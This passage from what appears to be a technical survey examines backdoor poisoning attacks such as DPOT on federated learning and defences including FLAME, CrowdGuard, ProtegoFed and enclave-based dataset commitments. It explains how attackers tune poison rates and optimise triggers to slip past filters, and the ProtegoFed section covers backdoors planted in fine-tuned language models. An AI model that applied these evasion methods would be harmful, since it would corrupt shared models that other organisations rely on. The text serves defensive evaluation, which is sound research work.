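Zhang, Gong and Reiter also varied the ratio of malicious clients. Such a sweep should begin at 0% rather than at the lowest ratio an attacker might realistically control. If the attack success rate is already high at 0%, the slope of the curve is more informative about the attack than any single point on it.

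#### Scaling the updates

Zhang, Gong and Reiter also tested the attack on the FEMNIST handwriting dataset without assuming trusted execution environments, and let the malicious clients scale up their updates. This made the attack less successful against FLAME.

A likely explanation is that FLAME compares the directions of clients' whole models, including the part they all received from the server. Suppose the global model is (10, 0), an honest update is (0, 1) and a malicious one is (0, −1). The clients' models are then (10, 1) and (10, −1), which point almost the same way, with a cosine similarity of 0.98. If the attacker multiplies its update by ten, its model becomes (10, −10) and the similarity falls to 0.63. Scaling therefore makes the attacker easier to separate from the others, and if the update gets through, FLAME shortens it to the median length anyway.

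For a server that already runs FLAME, attested training may reduce the risk from DPOT very little, because the attacker wouldn't have scaled its updates anyway. But scaling is only one way to forge an update, and a crude one. Fenaux and colleagues broke FLAME on CIFAR-10 by training two malicious clients out of 20 to stay close to the group that FLAME accepts, and reached an ASR of 55.6%. An enclave would prevent that, because the attack adds terms to the training loss.

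### The same trigger with no poisoned client

Zhang, Gong and Reiter also trained the system with only honest clients and applied their trigger search to its global models. Under FedAvg, the optimised trigger had an attack success rate (ASR) of 55.6%. Under FLAME, its average ASR was 51.0% without poisoning and 56.1% with it.

The model trained with FedAvg classified more than half of the triggered images as the target class, even though no client had trained on the trigger. The result was similar for DOPA's trigger in Section 6.

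Subtracting one ASR from the other understates what poisoning did when the control is already high, since there is less room for improvement. If *A* is the ASR with poisoning and *C* the ASR in the control, a fairer measure is the share of the remaining images that poisoning added:

$$G = \frac{A - C}{1 - C}$$

Under FedAvg, *A* is 100% and *C* is 55.6%, so *G* is 100%. Poisoned training made the attack succeed on every image where the pattern alone failed, so it clearly planted a backdoor. Under FLAME, *G* is 5.1/49.0, or about 10%.

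This shows FLAME's effect more accurately than the 59.8% in the first table. FLAME removed most of what poisoned clients add to the attack. The remainder was mostly an adversarial pattern, which no aggregation rule can remove (Section 6). An operator who saw only the 59.8% might replace FLAME with another filter and get the same result.

FLAME may not have achieved this by rejecting the malicious updates. It may have accepted them but scaled them down or covered them with noise. Or the updates may have changed the model little, since a trigger that already works leaves little error to correct (Section 6). The FedAvg result counts against this last explanation, because the same kind of update raised the ASR there from about half to 100%. A record of which clients FLAME accepted in each round would show whether it rejected the malicious updates.

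Chance may also explain part of the 5.1-point gap. CIFAR-10 has 9,000 test images outside any one target class, so the choice of test images adds an error of only about half a point to each ASR. Training adds more uncertainty, because a different random seed produces a different model and trigger.

The ablation also weakens the argument that DPOT hides its updates. If concealment were the main reason DPOT succeeds against FLAME, poisoning should have added much more than 5 points. The median and RFA results are better evidence that malicious updates can get past an aggregation rule, provided the pattern alone scores about as low under those rules as under FedAvg. But the updates may get past because the rules are weak rather than because DPOT conceals them well. Testing a fixed trigger under the same two rules would distinguish between these explanations.

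The control matters for FLCert for a different reason. The vote protects a prediction as long as the models from honest groups get it right, but an adversarial pattern can fool those models too, so that they vote for the target label along with the corrupted ones. How often this happens depends on how often one pattern transfers between models that different clients trained, and the DOPA result suggests that it sometimes does.

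### Newer defences

#### Cleaning the model after aggregation

Rules based on outliers miss small deviations (Section 5), so Fenaux and colleagues argue that a server should combine these rules with a step that removes backdoors from the finished model. In their version, called clipped super-fine-tuning, the server trains the global model further on a small set of clean data, with a learning rate that rises and falls sharply and a limit on the length of each gradient. This easily undoes small deviations, while the outlier rules filter out large ones.

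The CIFAR-10 experiments had 20 clients and used 2,000 clean images, which was 4% of the training data and fewer than the average client held. Even with eight malicious clients, the fixed-pattern attack from *BadNets* reached an attack success rate of only 3% to 4% against fine-tuning combined with FLAME, Krum or a third filter, Multi-Metrics. The distributed trigger attack (DBA) did no better. An attacker can plant a fixed trigger by changing only the training data, so these results are relevant to attested training.

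The defence reduced main-task accuracy in the fixed-pattern tests to between 74% and 79%, compared with about 85% for an undefended model under attack. This loss is larger than the 2-point limit that Section 2 sets for attackers, so an operator should decide how much accuracy the protection is worth. The server also needs clean data of the right kind, which it may not have if clients joined because nobody could pool their data.

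Their attacks didn't include a trigger re-optimised on each global model, such as DPOT's. The theory would class DPOT as one of the small deviations that fine-tuning removes, and fine-tuning may well remove whatever the model learned from the poisoned clients. It can't be expected to remove the rest of the trigger's effect, because DPOT's trigger also worked on models trained only on clean data. Fine-tuning might stop an earlier trigger from working, but an attacker who can read the finished model can search for a new one.

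#### Learning what honest updates look like

Sameera and colleagues designed GShield to defend against data poisoning, so it seems well suited to attested training. In its first rounds, it groups updates by direction, treats the largest dense group as honest, and records the mean and spread of the similarities within that group. In later rounds, it rejects updates that fall outside the range defined by those two values.

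Sameera and colleagues tested GShield against label flipping, in which malicious clients relabel all their images of one class without adding a trigger. They report that GShield improved accuracy on the attacked class by 43% to 65%. Flipping a whole class contradicts the labels that honest clients give to images of that class, so it should disturb the update more than a trigger that already causes the model to misclassify images. The result is therefore only weak evidence of how well GShield would work against DPOT.

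GShield also assumes that no client attacks during the first phase, which attestation can't guarantee. An attacker could wait until the phase is over and meanwhile learn what an honest update looks like by training the real program on clean photographs.

#### Comparing behaviour instead of parameters

FL-CLEANER runs each client's model on a small set of inputs chosen by the server and examines the activations, the numbers the model's inner layers produce. (Ben Ghali and colleagues call these inputs a "trigger set", but the inputs are unrelated to the backdoor's trigger.) A second network learns beforehand to reconstruct the activations of a model trained on clean data. If it reconstructs a client's activations badly, FL-CLEANER treats that client as suspect.

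On two sets of small greyscale images, FL-CLEANER misclassified fewer than 1% of honest clients despite uneven data. It aims to completely block attacks that ruin the model, but only to lower the ASR of backdoors. A backdoored model is designed to behave normally on clean inputs, so FL-CLEANER depends on poisoned training leaving some trace in the inner layers. DPOT's trigger search may reduce both the update and that trace.

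### A protocol for testing a defence

The DPOT experiments suggest most of what a test should include. Every client must run the enclave's program with the enclave's settings, and the trigger must be in the image files before the program processes them (see Section 4).

The basic set of runs looks like this, for each aggregation rule under test:

| Run | Malicious clients | Trigger | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
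| Honest system | None | None | Accuracy lost to the defence, honest clients rejected |
| No-poisoning baseline | None | Optimised on each global model | What the pattern does by itself |
| Fixed-trigger attack | Expected number | The same in every round | What plain poisoning does |
| Optimised attack | Expected number | Optimised on each global model | The full attack |
| Frozen trigger | Expected number | Saved at one round, tested on later models | Whether the attacker must keep updating it |

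#### The no-poisoning baseline

Besides the search method and pixel limit (Section 6), the baseline should share the attack's number of search steps and target label. Some classes are easier targets than others, so a baseline for "speed limit" can't be used for an attack that targets "no entry". The baseline search should also use the same images as the attacker's search. If the attacker optimises the trigger on two clients' photographs, the baseline search should use them too, but those photographs should be correctly labelled and free of the trigger during training.

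It also helps to test the attacked system's trigger on the honest system's model from the same round. If the trigger scores 95% on the attacked model and 15% on the honest one, poisoned training probably caused the difference. If it scores about the same on both, the pattern works without poisoning. A low score on the honest model isn't conclusive, because the attacker tuned the trigger to a different model, so the baseline is still needed.

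#### Freezing the trigger

Measuring ASR with a freshly optimised trigger assumes that the attacker can always produce a new one. This is true of someone who uploads altered images to a website, but not of someone who has printed a hundred stickers. Evaluators can test the second case by saving the trigger at, say, round 100 and measuring its ASR on the global models of rounds 110, 150 and 200.

Evaluators can do this twice, once while malicious clients continue to train on newer triggers and once after they stop. If *Enhancing the Effectiveness and Durability of Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning* is right that honest updates easily dilute a backdoor built on an adversarial trigger (Section 6), a frozen trigger should weaken quickly in the second case. If it still works long after the attack, testing it on the honest system's models from the same rounds shows whether a backdoor survived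 or the models share a lasting weakness.

#### Participation and malicious ratio

Full participation, as in the DPOT experiments, is realistic for a small group of institutions. In a larger system, the server usually samples clients, and this changes the attack in more than one way. If it picks 10 of 50 clients at random and two are malicious, then:

- 64% of rounds have no malicious client
- 33% have one, with a tenth of the average
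- 4% have both, with a fifth of it

Honest updates weaken the backdoor in rounds without a malicious client (Section 2), but a rule that tolerates only a small malicious minority works less well in rounds with two. The attacker's trigger may also be several rounds old when the server next picks one of the attacker's clients. Sampling may partly explain why Dao and colleagues' fixed pattern reached only 58.2% (Section 4) despite a larger malicious share than in the DPOT tests, although other settings also differed.

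The shares of malicious clients to test should come from the deployment (Section 2). A simulation with 50 clients can't represent a share as small as 0.1%, because one client is already 2% of the total. For a large deployment, the experimenter therefore has to simulate many more clients or let a malicious client join only in occasional rounds. Reporting the number of malicious clients is also better than reporting a rounded percentage.

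#### Uneven data

The test data should differ between clients about as much as the real data do. In *SoK* (2025), a benchmark of poisoning attacks and defences, the fixed-pattern attack on handwritten digits was more successful when clients held dissimilar data. Its average ASR across defences rose from 50.1% to 89.8% with the training method FedSGD, and from 63.0% to 90.2% with FedOpt. The distributed trigger became less successful with uneven data with both methods, falling from 45.1% to 18.4% with FedSGD. Results for one attack therefore can't be assumed to hold for another, even when both paste pixels onto images.

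#### An attacker who knows the rule

Attackers with a copy of the training program can test poisoned data before using it, so a defence should be tested against an attacker who has tuned the data to evade it. The simplest thing to tune is the poison rate, the share of local data that is poisoned. DPOT poisons half, but against a strict filter the attacker may do better with 5% or 10%, because a lower rate can get the update accepted even though it weakens the backdoor. Experimenters can try several rates against each defence and report the worst result for the defender. The attacker may also vary the trigger size, the number of copied images and the clean images that accompany the poisoned ones.

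For each round, the experimenter should record which updates the rule accepted, how much it shrank them, and how many honest clients it rejected. These records help distinguish a defence that finds malicious clients from one that only slows training for all clients. They also show whether an optimised trigger makes an update harder to detect, which the ASR doesn't measure.

#### Seeds

Each experiment needs several runs with different random seeds, which change the starting model, how the data is divided and which clients are selected. Fenaux and colleagues averaged their main results over three runs. Three runs are enough to distinguish an ASR of 4% from one of 90%, but not to interpret the 5.1-point gap under FLAME.

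If the ASR varies between runs with a standard deviation *s*, the difference between the averages of two sets of *k* runs has a standard error of

$$s\sqrt{\frac{2}{k}}$$

With *s* = 5 points and three runs each, a difference has to exceed about 8 points to be twice its standard error. A difference of 5.1 points would require eight runs with poisoning and eight without to meet that threshold. Using the same seeds in both sets can reduce that number by removing some of the variation unrelated to the attack. The individual results are worth publishing alongside the average, because an average ASR of 50% could mean that every run scored near 50%, or that the backdoor worked completely in half of the runs and failed in the others.

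## Using the enclave to check data and models

Server-side defences can examine only the updates. A client's enclave also holds the training data, so a measured program can examine the data there and report the result without sending the data to the server. A designer would probably start by locking the dataset, because filtering achieves little if the client can swap the data afterwards.

### Committing to a dataset

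A dataset commitment is a signed fingerprint of a client's data that the client registers before training. In ExclaveFL, Guo and colleagues build it with a Merkle tree. Software divides the disk image that holds the data into blocks, hashes each block, and then repeatedly hashes those hashes together until a single root hash remains. Changing one pixel of a photograph changes the hash of its block and every hash above it, including the root. The client publishes the root combined with a random number, so the fingerprint doesn't reveal the data. When the training program reads a block, the enclave checks that block against the tree.

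ExclaveFL also attests each task separately. In the basic design, a round has four tasks. Clients train the model and add noise to the result for privacy, then the server's operator averages the results and updates the global model. Each task runs in its own enclave and produces a new report every time. For one run of the training task, the report covers

$$v = (\text{in},\ \text{code},\ \text{out}), \qquad \text{in} = \{c_k,\ H(w_t)\}, \qquad \text{out} = \{H(w_{t+1}^k)\}$$

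where $c_k$ is the client's dataset commitment and $H$ a hash function. The hardware signs the report. The client adds a signature under its long-term identity and registers the statement in a public ledger that accepts new entries but doesn't allow anyone to change old ones.

After training, an auditor turns the ledger into a graph. Each report with a valid signature becomes a node, and the auditor links two nodes if an output of one matches an input of the other. An honest training job produces a predictable graph, and deviations from it point to particular kinds of tampering:

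| Tampering | What the auditor finds |
|---|---|
| A client changes its dataset between rounds | A new commitment among the inputs |
| Someone alters a model between two tasks | An input that no task produced |
| A client runs a modified program | An unexpected code measurement |
| A client skips the noise | A missing node |
| A client resends an old result | A link that spans several rounds |
| The operator leaves out a client's updates | A missing link to the averaging task |

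According to its abstract, ExclaveFL detects a wide range of attacks, but the experiments measured only speed. Guo and colleagues didn't carry out any of the attacks. They argue from the structure of the graph that an auditor would find each kind of tampering. The argument is convincing for tampering that changes a hash, as long as the hardware is secure. It is weaker for poisoned data, because the auditor has to compare the data's commitment with an expected one. If a client poisons its data before registering it, the expected commitment is computed from the poisoned data, so the two match.

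In the speed tests, four clients trained six models for ten rounds. ExclaveFL reduced training speed by 5% to 9% for five of the models and by 29% for LeNet, which is so small that the fixed overhead of attestation took up much of the time. Running each client in a single protected virtual machine, without separate reports for each task, reduced speed by 6% or less for the five larger models. Reading from the protected disk was 62% slower than from an ordinary one, which slows training if it has to wait for data.

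The system is named after the "exclave", a hardware feature that would protect a program from changes but keep nothing secret, so that leaked secrets couldn't undermine the evidence. Processors didn't support exclaves when the paper came out in 2024, so the prototype used AMD SEV-SNP. Guo and colleagues considered leaks more common than flaws that let an attacker alter a protected program, but several of the 2026 attacks in Section 3 exploit such flaws on SEV-SNP.

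The audit also happens too late to keep a bad update out of the model. To keep it out, the server has to compare each client's commitment with the registered one before averaging. This comparison takes almost no time.

#### What a commitment would do to a backdoor

Once a client has committed to a registered dataset, the server would reject an update trained on images with DPOT's latest trigger, and the attacker would have to include the triggers in that dataset. Both points are inferences, since the ExclaveFL experiments didn't include a backdoor.

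A commitment wouldn't stop an attacker who chooses the poisoned data in advance. The attacker could register images with a yellow square and false labels, and the enclave would train on them in every round. The results in Section 7 suggest that restricting the attacker to a fixed trigger would weaken the attack only slightly under FedAvg and more under FLAME. A commitment also doesn't restrict what an attacker pastes onto an image after training, so it doesn't protect against adversarial patterns.

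Before registering, an attacker could also train a substitute model on their own data, optimise several triggers against it, and include them all in the data they commit to. Collecting every commitment before sending out the first global model prevents anyone from optimising a trigger on that model. This precaution is useless if training starts from a public pre-trained model.

*On the Inference (In-)Security of Vertical Federated Learning* (2025) has the same limitation in a different setting, where the parties hold different information about the same people. Its enclave hashes a party's dataset before the first stage and checks the hash again when the party uses the data for predictions. This catches later changes but assumes the data is authentic when the enclave first hashes it.

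A commitment can still help after an attack. If someone discovers a backdoor in the finished model, an investigator can ask each client to produce the data behind its registered fingerprint. A client that trained on false labels then has to show them or refuse. The investigator has to look at private data, so the members should agree beforehand on who may inspect it and when.

#### Clients with new data

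Clients collect new data over time, such as a hospital's patient records or a phone's photographs, so a rule that forbids all changes to their datasets would eventually leave the model out of date. Clients could instead register a new dataset at fixed intervals, such as every 50 rounds. An attacker could then update the trigger only at those times, and the frozen-trigger test in Section 7 would measure how much the delay weakens the attack.

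Alternatively, the server could let clients add examples but not remove or edit them. A suitable hash tree can prove that the new dataset contains all of the old one. If a client with 1,000 photographs may add 1% per round, an attacker could put the newest trigger on only ten images, compared with 500 at DPOT's usual poison rate of half. Images with older triggers would remain in the dataset for an investigator to find. A strict growth limit would also restrict honest clients, particularly when conditions change quickly. If the system honours requests to delete data, BadFU (Section 4) remains possible.

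*Zero-Trust Federated Learning for Connected Aftermarket Devices* (2026) describes a similar drawback in a system that checks clients' updates. In a synthetic test, a simulated heatwave changed vehicles' temperature and voltage readings. Genuine changes like these can delay a client's contribution. Before quarantining a client, the system can request a new attestation, observe the client for longer or ask a person to review the case. A server that receives an unexpected dataset commitment could follow the same steps.

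### Filtering data the server can't see

If the filter is part of the measured program, the owner can't skip it. It can start with simple checks, such as rejecting malformed files and removing duplicates. Removing duplicates also makes it harder for a client to increase its weight by copying images.

Checking the labels is harder. The enclave could run the current global model on each image and set aside those whose label differs from the model's prediction. This would probably catch many stop signs that have an ordinary yellow square and the label "speed limit". It would work poorly against DPOT, whose triggers already tend to fool the global model. A separate model would work better, but optimised triggers can transfer between models, as DOPA's did in Section 6.

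#### Filters built for central training

Other filters look for groups of examples that affect the model in an unusual way. Researchers developed many of these filters for datasets stored in one place, where even a low poison rate gives the filter hundreds of poisoned examples to group together, while a single client may have only a handful.

*ProtegoFed* (Zhao, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested such filters on language models that clients fine-tuned to answer questions. The attacker is the outsider of Section 2, who plants poisoned examples in data that honest organisations collect. In the main tests, 25 clients had equal amounts of similar data, and a tenth of each client's examples were poisoned. For three of the four datasets, each client had 20 poisoned examples out of 200. The triggers were inserted words, an inserted sentence, a combination of words in different parts of the input, and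 a rewrite in the style of the Bible.

CUBE, a filter that trains an extra model on the local data, found no poisoned examples in any of these tests. GraCeFul, which groups examples by the gradients they produce, did better but was unreliable. The table gives ranges over the four triggers, and "found" means the share of poisoned examples that the filter identified.

| Dataset | GraCeFul: found | GraCeFul: ASR | ProtegoFed: found | ProtegoFed: ASR |
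|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebQA | 68–83% | 30–80% | 92–100% | 0% |
| FreebaseQA | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| CoQA | 72–92% | 1–94% | 100% | 0% |
| NQ | 82–96% | 1–20% | 99–100% | 0% |

The share of poisoned examples that a filter finds is a poor guide to how well the attack still works. On CoQA, GraCeFul found 88% of the poisoned examples with inserted words and 84% of those in biblical style, but the attack success rate was 1.4% for inserted words and 93.8% for biblical style. GraCeFul also removed a lot of clean data. For inserted words on WebQA, the published scores imply that about four in five of the examples it flagged were clean.

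GraCeFul became even less reliable when the poison rate ranged from 0% to 40% across clients, finding between 34% and 97% of the poisoned examples, depending on the dataset and trigger. A filter that works on pooled data may therefore fail on small, uneven local datasets, and an assessor should test it on datasets of the size that clients have.

#### Sharing a reference point

ProtegoFed solves this problem by giving clients a shared reference. Before the first round, each client calculates each example's gradient for a small part of the model's last layer. It breaks these gradients into frequencies with a cosine transform, because backdoor examples tend to be stronger in the low frequencies. It then groups the examples and sends the server the average of its largest group. The server groups the clients' averages and sends back the average of the largest group. Each client adds this average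 to its own data, groups everything again, and keeps only the examples grouped with it.

This corrects clients whose largest group is the poisoned one. In one test, 60% of the clients had 70% of their data poisoned, half of them with one attacker's examples and half with another's. The filter found 11% of the poisoned examples without the shared point and 99% with it. The whole procedure took about 13 seconds, roughly 1% of the training time, and reduced accuracy by less than one percentage point on completely clean data.

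Zhao and colleagues rely on honest clients to run the filter. Even when up to 40% of clients were malicious and both skipped the filter and sent the server misleading averages, the honest clients found at least 99% of the poisoned examples in their own data. Inside an enclave, the malicious clients would have to run the filter too, and could influence its averages only through their data. If a dataset commitment prevents the data from changing, one pass before training is enough. Otherwise, the enclave has to repeat the filter every round.

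None of this shows that the method would stop DPOT, because the tests used text and fixed triggers and did not run in an enclave. If DPOT's triggered images produce small gradients (Section 6), a filter that groups gradients might place them among the clean ones. Zhao and colleagues tested one attacker who tried to evade the filter by giving a single trigger four different outputs. The share of poisoned examples found fell to 62%, but the attack had an ASR below 1% even without the filter, so the test provides little evidence about an attack that both works and evades detection.

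An attacker who knows the filter can also run it outside the enclave and discard every image that fails. The server could make this harder by encrypting part of the filter before sending it to the enclave, and the enclave would have to hide which images it removed.

In *SABRE-FL*, Khan, Chandio and Anwar (2025) avoid the shortage of local data by training a detector in advance on unrelated images. Their clients adapt CLIP, a model that links images and text, by training only a short list of numbers called a prompt. CLIP's image model stays frozen, so the detector can learn how triggers alter that model's output without any client's data. The server uses the detector to filter clients' updates. A client's enclave could perhaps run a similar detector directly on the images, even if it had very few. However, this depends on a frozen image model, which ordinary federated training doesn't have.

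#### Checking data against physical laws

Some data must obey rules that an outsider can verify. In *Physics-Attested Federated Learning*, Nijsse, Su and colleagues (2026) studied water plants that jointly train a detector for cyberattacks. A running pump should produce a flow, and a tank's level should change with the water entering and leaving it. Their software learned such rules from clean recordings and rejected a client's data if more than 1% of the rows broke one.

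Three of the ten clients were attackers, and they labelled recordings of real attacks as normal operation so that the detector would ignore similar attacks later. This is targeted data poisoning rather than a triggered backdoor. The researchers also gave the attackers the rules and let them alter the recordings to comply. With nine rules, the check removed 78% of the damage (95% confidence interval 57% to 97%). More than half of the damage disappeared because changing the recordings to fit the rules made them less effective. Of 60 altered datasets, 38 still passed. The check rejected none of the 25 honest datasets.

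Nijsse and colleagues check data with a cryptographic proof instead of an enclave. Checking 32 of 1,024 rows takes 12 seconds and 3.8 GB of memory, and the proof doesn't show that the client trained on the data that was checked. An enclave could check every row and then train on the same rows, which would solve this problem without the proof, but the check would then depend entirely on the hardware's security.

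This kind of filter suits sensors that measure connected parts of one process. On a test plant with boilers and steam turbines, the software found almost no usable rules and accepted everything. Few such rules apply to photographs of road signs, and a yellow square on a stop sign breaks none of them.

### Letting clients examine one another's models

CrowdGuard, Rieger and colleagues' system from Section 2, checks the trained models instead of the data. The server's enclave sends the current round's models to the clients' enclaves, and each one uses its client's data to check the models for signs of a backdoor.

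Honest clients don't know the trigger, so CrowdGuard can't simply test for it. Instead, each enclave runs its owner's ordinary examples through every model and records the output of every layer. For each example and layer, it measures how far the output of model $m$ lies from the global model's output, $d_m$, and divides this by the distance for the owner's own model, $d_{\text{own}}$. It then exaggerates the difference:

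$$r = \frac{d_m}{d_{\text{own}}}, \qquad \text{score} = \text{sign}(r-1)\,(r-1)^2$$

A model with $r$ = 1.2 scores 0.04 and one with $r$ = 3 scores 4, so a 2.5-fold difference in distance becomes a hundredfold difference in score.

The enclave averages the scores for each class, reduces each model's results to a single number, and uses statistical tests to check whether some models differ significantly from the rest. If they do, it divides the models into two groups, marks the smaller as suspicious, and repeats the tests on the larger. It runs this analysis twice, using a different distance measure each time, and sends the server a vote on every model.

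A malicious owner can influence the enclave's votes by feeding it misleading examples, so the enclave keeps the models secret but doesn't guarantee honest votes. The server groups similar sets of votes, discards the smaller group and takes a majority of the rest. A dataset commitment could help here too, by forcing a client to use the same data for training and voting.

Rieger and colleagues report that CrowdGuard removed 100% of poisoned models and kept 100% of honest ones in a wide range of scenarios, including some where clients had similar data and others where their data was very different. The datasets included CIFAR-10 and handwritten digits. The design assumes that the enclaves are secure and that fewer than half of the clients are malicious, both overall and in each round. It is intended mainly for institutions, which can have powerful machines.

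Checking 20 models took a client 29.5 seconds on average. Network traffic may be a bigger burden. A ResNet-18 model takes up about 43 MB, so each client would receive about 860 MB per round to check 20 of them, and all 20 clients together would receive about 17 GB.

#### The objection from DPOT

CrowdGuard relies on the argument that an attacker can't plant an effective backdoor without changing how some layers behave. The concealment argument for DPOT (Section 6) challenges this. If training on the triggered images barely changes any layer, a client that runs clean images through the model may not detect the backdoor.

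No published experiment appears to have tested CrowdGuard against DPOT. CrowdGuard came out a few months before DPOT, and Zhang, Gong and Reiter tested DPOT against server-side aggregation rules. CrowdGuard's 100% detection rates therefore may not hold for DPOT, and the results against those rules don't show that DPOT would evade CrowdGuard. Under FedAvg, poisoned training clearly made the trigger more successful (Section 7), so the malicious updates must have changed the model, and CrowdGuard might detect that change.

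A test would need the no-poisoning baseline from Section 7, because CrowdGuard can't remove misclassifications that the pattern causes without poisoning. Attested training should help CrowdGuard in one respect, because a malicious client could no longer add terms to its training loss to make its layers look normal.

### Capping a client's influence

The simplest cap gives every client the same weight (Section 2). If honest clients have very different amounts of data, the operator may prefer to weight clients by their number of examples, up to a limit. In the example from Section 5, two of the 50 clients had ten times the normal amount of data, which gave them 29% of the weight. A limit of twice the normal amount reduces this to 4/52, or 7.7%.

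The enclave should also limit the number of training steps, since extra steps can lengthen an update (Section 5). It could draw a random sample of at most 2,000 examples each round and train only on those. If the enclave chooses the sample and the batch order using a seed the owner can't predict, it also prevents data-ordering attacks. Neither measure adds much computation.

A cap also limits the influence of honest clients with a lot of data. A hospital with ten times the usual number of scans would count only twice as much as the others, and the model might learn less about rare diseases that mainly this hospital sees. A cap also gives attackers a reason to split their data among several fake clients, so the server has to tie each client to a processor or an institution. It doesn't reduce the influence of a malicious client of normal size.

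### Keeping the global model secret

DPOT, A3FL and DOPA all optimise their triggers on a copy of the global model. If the server encrypts the model so that only the enclave can read it, the client's owner can't optimise triggers on it or try training it on different datasets outside the enclave.

Besides keeping the model secret, the enclave then has to encrypt the update before sending it out, since an update shows how the model responded to the owner's data. It also shouldn't write the training loss to a file the owner can read. An owner who could load different datasets and see the loss for each would learn which trigger the model already accepts. A dataset commitment would limit such experiments.

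Keeping the model secret also requires hardware that protects confidentiality. Exclaves deliberately don't protect it, so a designer who wants a secret model can't use Guo and colleagues' design as it stands. Some of the attacks in Section 3 let an owner read protected memory on existing processors.

Secrecy fails altogether if clients need a readable copy of the model for their own predictions, as in Section 2. The designer then has a few imperfect options:

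- The enclave can make the predictions and release only the answers. The attacker can still learn from the answers by changing an image slightly and watching the result. Testing each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image separately takes 3,072 queries, so a limit on queries slows the search.
- The server can release a model only every 50 rounds, say. Attackers would have to optimise triggers on an old model, but honest clients would also have to use it.
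- The server can keep every model secret until training ends. This prevents attackers from adapting their poison to the real model during training, but not from searching for an adversarial pattern on the released one.

All three options are weaker against an attacker who optimises the trigger on a substitute model (Section 2), so secrecy makes the attack harder but doesn't prevent it.

### Signed sensor data

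The controls described so far don't establish where the data came from. Nijsse and colleagues conclude that their physical rules can't catch genuine recordings that break none of them, such as old segments spliced in a new order, and that detecting these would require cryptographic evidence of the data's origin.

A signing key inside the camera could let the enclave check photographs. The camera signs each picture along with the time and a running number, and the enclave accepts only pictures with valid signatures. If the attacker pastes a yellow square onto a picture, the signature no longer matches. The running number would expose copied or reordered pictures.

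Requiring photographs to be signed by the camera would be a strong control against DPOT as tested, since DPOT alters existing image files. It would also be expensive, because clients would need new cameras, and they could not train on their old, unsigned photographs. Any resizing or cropping would have to happen inside the enclave, because it changes the file. The owner of a malicious client also has the camera and may be able to extract its key, or could point it at a screen that shows an altered picture.

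A camera's signature doesn't prevent an attacker from placing a trigger in the scene being photographed. If an attacker puts a yellow Post-it note on a stop sign, the camera takes an accurate photograph of both and gives it a valid signature. Semantic triggers (Section 1) don't require a sticker, because an attacker can find and photograph them.

Only the label in the training example is then false, and the camera doesn't supply it. A labeller can sign the label too, but the signature shows who chose it, not whether it is right. For road signs, the enclave could check the label against a road authority's register, using the location that the camera recorded. Most kinds of data have no such register. A second labeller, independent of the client, could check the label instead, but would have to see the photograph.
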